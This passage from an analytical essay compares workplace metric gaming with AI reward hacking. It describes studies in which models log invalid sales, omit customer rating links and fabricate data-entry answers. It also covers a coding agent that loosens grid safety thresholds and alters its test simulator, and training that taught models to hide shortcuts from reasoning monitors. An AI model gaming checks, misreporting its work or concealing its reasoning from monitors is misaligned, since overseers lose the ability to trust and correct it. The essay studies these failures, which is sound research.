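| Length of chat | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer satisfaction | No meaningful change | Up 0.04 points on a five-point scale |
| Problem solved | Up 1.3 points, not significant | No significant change in repeat contacts |

Alibaba's agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, which partly explains why the effect on speed was small. Customers were slightly happier, but about 38% of them returned with the same problem, just as before. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant helped agents communicate but gave them no new authority, such as the power to approve a refund outside the rules. A company that judged the tool only by customer ratings would have seen an improvement in quality, even though repeat contacts had not fallen.

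Both studies found that the best agents' service got slightly worse. Among the top fifth of agents at Alibaba, access to the software lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. These agents spent more time away in other customers' chats and replied more slowly, which the researchers interpret as a disrupted routine. Part of the effect may be regression to the mean, in which agents with unusually lucky ratings one month look more ordinary the next. That could explain why the reported effects on ratings across the five skill groups average roughly four times the overall effect. The average is about 0.16 points if the one insignificant effect counts as zero. Still, similar results at two very different companies are a good reason not to make top agents follow the software.

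### AI agents and the customers who never reach a person

AI systems increasingly answer customers directly. Companies often judge these systems by containment, also called deflection, the share of customers who finish without reaching a person. Like handle time, containment is easy to record and directly related to staffing costs, but it counts a customer who gave up as a success.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Say that two AI agents each serve 1,000 customers:

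| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved by the AI | 400 | 450 |
| Customer gave up | 250 | 50 |
| Customer reached a person | 350 | 500 |
| Containment | 65% | 50% |

Agent A has the higher containment even though it solves fewer problems. A company could also raise containment by hiding the option to speak to a person. O'Brady says companies are already making it harder to reach live staff, even when their chatbots have problems, because they want to cut labour and improve the tools.

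Vendors' figures rarely show how many customers got help. SnipVote's *Ringg's AI agents resolve up to 65% of customer calls with OpenAI* (2026) summarizes a success story published by OpenAI, whose models the agents use. The words "up to" suggest that 65% is a best case. Containment, the share of calls that end without reaching a human agent, was already about 80% in the early 2000s at the US bank that Gans and colleagues studied. The bank's automated phone system handled simple requests such as account balances, so a high containment rate is weak evidence of an AI agent's ability unless the company also reports how difficult the calls were.

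Other measures have similar problems. *AI Customer Service* (2026) reports on a study by Upfirst, an AI company, of more than 450,000 calls to 503 AI receptionists, which were judged by how often callers hung up. The receptionists' settings explained only about 13% of the differences in hang-up rates, and most callers who hung up did so in the first seconds, before interacting with the AI. A business that blamed its AI receptionist for every hang-up would therefore mostly be measuring something else. But callers hung up less often when the greeting disclosed that they were talking to an AI, and when the AI could transfer calls. If those links are causal, a business can keep more callers on the line by disclosing the AI and offering a way to reach a person, but judging the system by containment, the share of calls it handles without a person, would discourage transfers.

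Containment also changes the work of the human agents. Suppose a centre gets 600 simple calls of three minutes and 400 difficult ones of ten minutes, for an average of 5.8 minutes. An AI agent then takes over 500 of the simple calls. The human agents' average rises to 8.6 minutes, although nobody works more slowly. If the company keeps its old target of six minutes, the human agents can meet it only by rushing the difficult calls. O'Brady reports that agents now get more complicated calls from angrier customers, many of whom a chatbot has already failed to help, and that more agents are taking stress leave.

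Companies may be starting to look beyond these numbers. Knight (2026), in *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*, reports that analysts see the return on call-centre AI coming increasingly from solving customers' problems. A company could count a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't return by phone, chat or email within a few days, much as Alibaba did for its human agents. This would expose an AI agent that sends customers away with their problems unsolved, if they then contact the company again. It would miss customers who gave up, so the company would also have to ask a random sample of customers whether their problems were solved.

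## Which lessons apply to more capable AI systems

Much of the harm in these cases may come from companies that know their targets injure people and keep the targets anyway, rather than from companies that mistake a proxy for their goal. If most of the cases are like that, they are good evidence about whose interests companies consider, but weaker evidence that an AI system would pursue the wrong goal by accident.

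### Wrong metric or accepted cost

One way to tell whether the principal (the person or organisation the system is supposed to serve) chose a bad metric by mistake or accepted the harm is to see if it changes course without outside pressure once it knows about the harm. A principal that made a mistake wants to fix the metric because it is damaging something the principal values, while one that accepted the harm has no such reason to act until journalists, courts or regulators put pressure on it.

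| Case | Who bore most of the harm | What the company did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang-ups at an Israeli bank | Customers and the bank | Acted after its own manager found the cause | Mistake |
| Drivers' log-offs at Reagan National | Passengers and Uber | Capped the surge fee | Mistake |
| Amazon's work rates | Workers | Turned down its analysts' first proposals over productivity | Accepted cost, at least in 2020 |
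| Chinese delivery deadlines | Riders and other road users | Added time the day after a magazine exposed the problem | Accepted cost |
| Deliveroo's ranking | Riders | Dropped it two months before losing in court | Probably accepted cost |

The companies acted most readily when they bore some of the harm themselves. But a company's response to evidence of harm can be a misleading sign of its motives. A company can doubt the evidence in good faith, as Amazon's Core AI team later did about the Soteria studies of speed and injury. It can also act early because it expects a lawsuit, and outsiders may mistake this for an honest correction. In a large company, the analysts who know about the harm may not be the managers who set the target.

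An objective that leaves out a rider's safety endangers the rider whether the company forgot about safety or decided not to pay for it, but the remedy depends on which it was. A better metric fixes the problem only if the omission was a mistake. A decision to accept the danger calls for liability, regulation or bargaining power.

An AI system may also pursue something its developer never wanted, or do exactly what its developer or customer wants at other people's expense. Most of the workplace cases are evidence about the second problem, which could get worse even if researchers learn to make AI do what those developers and customers want. For example, software that served a delivery company's interests perfectly might find the shortest deadlines that riders would tolerate.

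### Simple rules run by people

Another objection is that most of these systems contain little AI. People both chose the targets and responded to them, so the cases are evidence about metrics and institutions more than about AI.

How a tired picker responds to a scanner is a poor guide to how a language model responds to a reward. But an incomplete objective can do damage whatever is optimizing it, and AI developers are also institutions with competitors and scores to beat. The closest thing to a machine optimizer in the Amazon documents is the Soteria team's calculation of a faster picking rate, with its sharp increase in write-ups.

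### The theory of incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when leaving something out of an objective is bound to do damage. In their model, a person's utility, U, rises with each of L attributes of the world. A robot changes the world to maximize an objective that includes only J of those attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the list of attribute levels and C increases with every attribute. Once the limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

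Their first result is that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute has fallen to its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the optimization would not have settled. This argument doesn't use the person's utility, so it applies equally to an attribute that somebody forgot and to one that somebody left out on purpose.

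The main result is that optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough to bring utility below that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and the attributes moving in pairs, the result looks like this:

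| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises by a quarter and then falls below its starting point. An optimizer too weak to get past the third row would look completely successful.

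The table also shows why minimum standards help. If a rule kept diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the system would stop with revenue and engagement at about 5.8 each. The true value would then be 19.7, almost the maximum, even though the system's objective was still incomplete. Guaranteed breaks and deadlines based on a safe speed work the same way.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the objective never changes, that the robot eventually gets the best possible score, and that all the attributes compete for the same limited resources. In real work, one attribute can sometimes improve without making another worse, as when an AI assistant made support agents faster without hurting quality. The model allows such gains only until resources run out, and it doesn't predict how soon that happens. It also assumes that the robot pursues the objective it was given. *Take Goodhart Seriously*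 (2025) argues that a trained system doesn't fully satisfy even its own training objective, so real AI has a second gap besides the one between that objective and the true goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, a higher score is a real improvement, but somebody has to protect a long and partly unknown list of things. The person can also revise the objective regularly or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot that does enormous damage for a tiny gain has to be switched off at once. If the robot at least doesn't waste resources, the person can keep redirecting it to whatever matters most at the time, and each step is an improvement as long as the world changes little between revisions.

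If a robot changes the world at a speed of at most ε and a person corrects it at intervals of δ, the world changes by at most εδ between corrections. A system that works ten times as fast therefore needs correcting ten times as often to keep the same limit. Workplace corrections, such as relaxing delivery deadlines in China, have often taken years.

### Later results

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code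 still passes the tests.

Their theorem sets a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain:

I ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

I is that information, in bits, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. V† is the value below which a result counts as catastrophic. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and spread of the value that results when an agent optimizes a goal unrelated to the designer's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, treats its two arguments as probabilities and measures how far apart they are. The amount of information required grows as particular outcomes become harder to reach and as acceptable results become rarer.

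Whether the minimum is out of reach depends on the values assumed. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the data developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that describing a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or, in an extension, nothing about outcomes outside the same group. Human preferences surely have more structure than that. But meeting the minimum wouldn't guarantee safety either, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the danger is.

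Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually patch a failure once they know about it. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can produce better results than the starting point, much like stopping at the third row of the table above.

A small error in the objective can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should pass through an intermediate step to reach a final goal worth M, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer also gives a reward of M/20 for being at the intermediate step, the agent does best by staying there forever. Companies that reward scan rates or short calls are likewise treating a means as an end.

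Other results are more reassuring. In the benign, bell-curve case of Goodhart's law, Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate that once scores are very high, the expected goal rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each extra point on the measure. Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the gap between goal and measure, and c is their covariance. If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, the goal rises by 0.8 for each extra point. If the gap tends to be larger when the goal is higher, with c equal to 1, it rises by about 0.71. A good enough proxy can therefore remain useful under heavy optimization, though nobody has shown that the objectives of advanced AI fit this case.

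### Omitted interests

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, greater capability makes omissions from a target more dangerous, because a stronger optimizer gets closer to the bottom of the table. But capability also makes omissions easier to correct. Meituan needed live traffic-light data before it could extend riders' deadlines by the time they actually waited at red lights, and a call centre with good software can count how many customers come back with the same problem. A capable AI may also understand what its principal wants better than any written target could express.

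All of this helps a principal that wants to account for interests its objective leaves out, but it does little for people whose interests the principal prefers to ignore. Greater capability therefore has mixed effects on harms the principal causes by mistake, but it probably worsens the harms the principal knowingly accepts.

### Feedback into targets

When riders run red lights to meet deadlines and the platform uses their times to set new ones, the measure partly reflects behaviour it caused. AI systems that change their surroundings can have the same problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm that affects its user's preferences, and find that optimizing the measure can become harmful even in this very simple setting. They suggest that such feedback loops may make very large gaps between measure and goal more common, and point out that tests on a fixed dataset can't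 detect this because the data doesn't react to the algorithm.

More capable systems could run such a loop much faster. Amazon reset its expected rates at most once a week, whereas software could adjust a target every few minutes. But capable software could also recognize trips on which riders broke the law and exclude those trips, as China's draft rules would require.

Updating an objective is also one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, so feedback isn't harmful in itself. The source of the data matters most. Revising a target using independent evidence, such as accident counts, can improve it, but a target based on scores that people achieved under pressure from the previous one can drift in any direction. This lesson applies more strongly to more capable AI systems mainly where nobody collects the independent evidence.

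### Gaming

The best-supported lesson is that greater capability can bring more gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave AI models eight tasks in which they could score well by doing something unintended. Several resemble the jobs in earlier cases:

- Customer service: the model should give every customer a link for rating its work. It games the task if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.
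- Sales: on the last day of the quarter, the valid sales aren't enough to meet the model's quota. It games the task if it reaches the quota by logging an invalid sale, such as somebody else's.
- Data entry: one of the task files is empty, and the model knows that the grading program checks little more than the format. It games the task if it makes up an answer without reporting the problem.

All the frontier models tested gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful answers to improve the models' reasoning. The later model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code.

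Part of the increase reflects ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. That makes it harder to tell whether training makes models more inclined to cheat, but it supports the claim that more capable models cheat more. Giving models more room to reason also raised the cheating rate in all six models tested, though for three the difference was within the margin of error.

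Besides capability, developers' choices probably matter, since Grok 4 gamed the most and two Claude models the least. Newer models have since overtaken these. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of reinforcement learning, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. To hack, a model apparently needs both the ability to find a loophole and training that rewards using it.

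Many workers game a measure because they can't meet the target honestly, and several of these tasks also couldn't be completed honestly. Allowing the models to skip an impossible data-entry task cut the rate of gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Ele.me's "report" button gave delayed riders a similar alternative to cheating. But the option to give up worked less well in coding, and it didn't help every model. Telling models not to use a specific trick almost eliminated gaming in the sales task but had less effect in coding, and developers often won't know the trick in advance.

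It is less clear whether a model that learns to game one task will misbehave more widely. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment, found consistent reward hacking but only inconsistent signs of wider misbehaviour.

Coordination could also be easier for AI. Uber drivers had to trust one another to log off together, but many copies of one model might make the same choice without any agreement because they had the same training. This is a conjecture, not a finding from these experiments.

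### Human review

Human review weakens as the number of decisions grows. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need more than 100 reviewers. A company with fewer reviewers can check a sample or approve most decisions unread, which is close to the symbolic review the Amsterdam court criticized. More capable systems also produce work that is harder to check. In 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote in *CoT Monitoring* that the only general strategy against reward hacking so far was to watch AI agents manually, and that this was unlikely to scale.

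Researchers saw promise in monitoring a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts. Models often mention in this text that they are about to take a shortcut, and another AI can read far more of it than people can. But the reasoning is itself a proxy for what the model does, and it can lose its value if training puts pressure on it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case where this happened at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),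 as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that those features track the number of shortcuts. It would have mentioned 89 and omitted 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and omitting 46. Hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone judging the training by the wording of the reasoning would have seen a great improvement.

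Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, so the penalty probably caused the decline. However, the run was small and not part of any production model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained informative, though less than before.

Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An AI developer can keep the monitor's findings out of training, although this leaves some visible misbehaviour unpunished. Employers have no equivalent option, because workers learn what gets them into trouble and adapt. Even for AI developers, keeping the findings out of training may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also found that a penalty for drifting too far from the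 original model led models to hack while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. Marklund and colleagues list that type of penalty among the ways to limit capability, so a measure that restrains a model may also make it harder to monitor.

### Brakes that AI training may lack

Several things limited the damage in the workplace cases, and some of them have no obvious equivalent when software does the work.

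Fatigue harms workers, but it also limits how far a company can push them. Past some point, a higher target produces injuries and mistakes instead of more output, and the injuries leave a record. Software doesn't tire, so its operator can keep optimizing for as long as the computing power is worth paying for.

Workers can also refuse. Uber drivers decline trips, and call-centre unions have negotiated limits on how managers use performance data. Developers can give a model a way to decline, as in the data-entry experiment, but they can also train the model not to use it.

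Workers can put pressure on a harsh employer by quitting, because the employer then has to recruit and train replacements. A model can't resign, so the company that uses it doesn't face that pressure. Customers can leave the company, but only if they notice the harm and have somewhere else to go, and bystanders don't have that option because they have no contract with the company.

Workers' complaints have been an especially valuable source of information. Packers at Fall River persuaded Amazon to lower their targets, and much of what outsiders know about Amazon's rates and Chinese delivery deadlines came from workers. If AI replaced those workers, far fewer people would see from the inside how the system operated. The system's logs might contain the same information, but the company would control them.

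Courts ordered companies to give riders and drivers explanations, compensate their unions and stop some practices, though the rulings often came years late. People harmed by an AI system can also sue, but they may find it harder to prove what caused the harm, especially if the system's objective was never public. A court can also do little about a training run that nobody outside the company knows about.

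Unlike employers, AI developers can stop a training run, restore an earlier version of the model, and repeat the run with one thing changed. Google could compare two runs to see what effect a penalty had, whereas Amazon's leaders turned down experiments that would have tested how discipline affected injuries. A developer that wants to correct a bad objective may be able to do it much faster than a warehouse operator could. But the developer decides whether to do any of this, so people have little protection if it is willing to accept harm to them.
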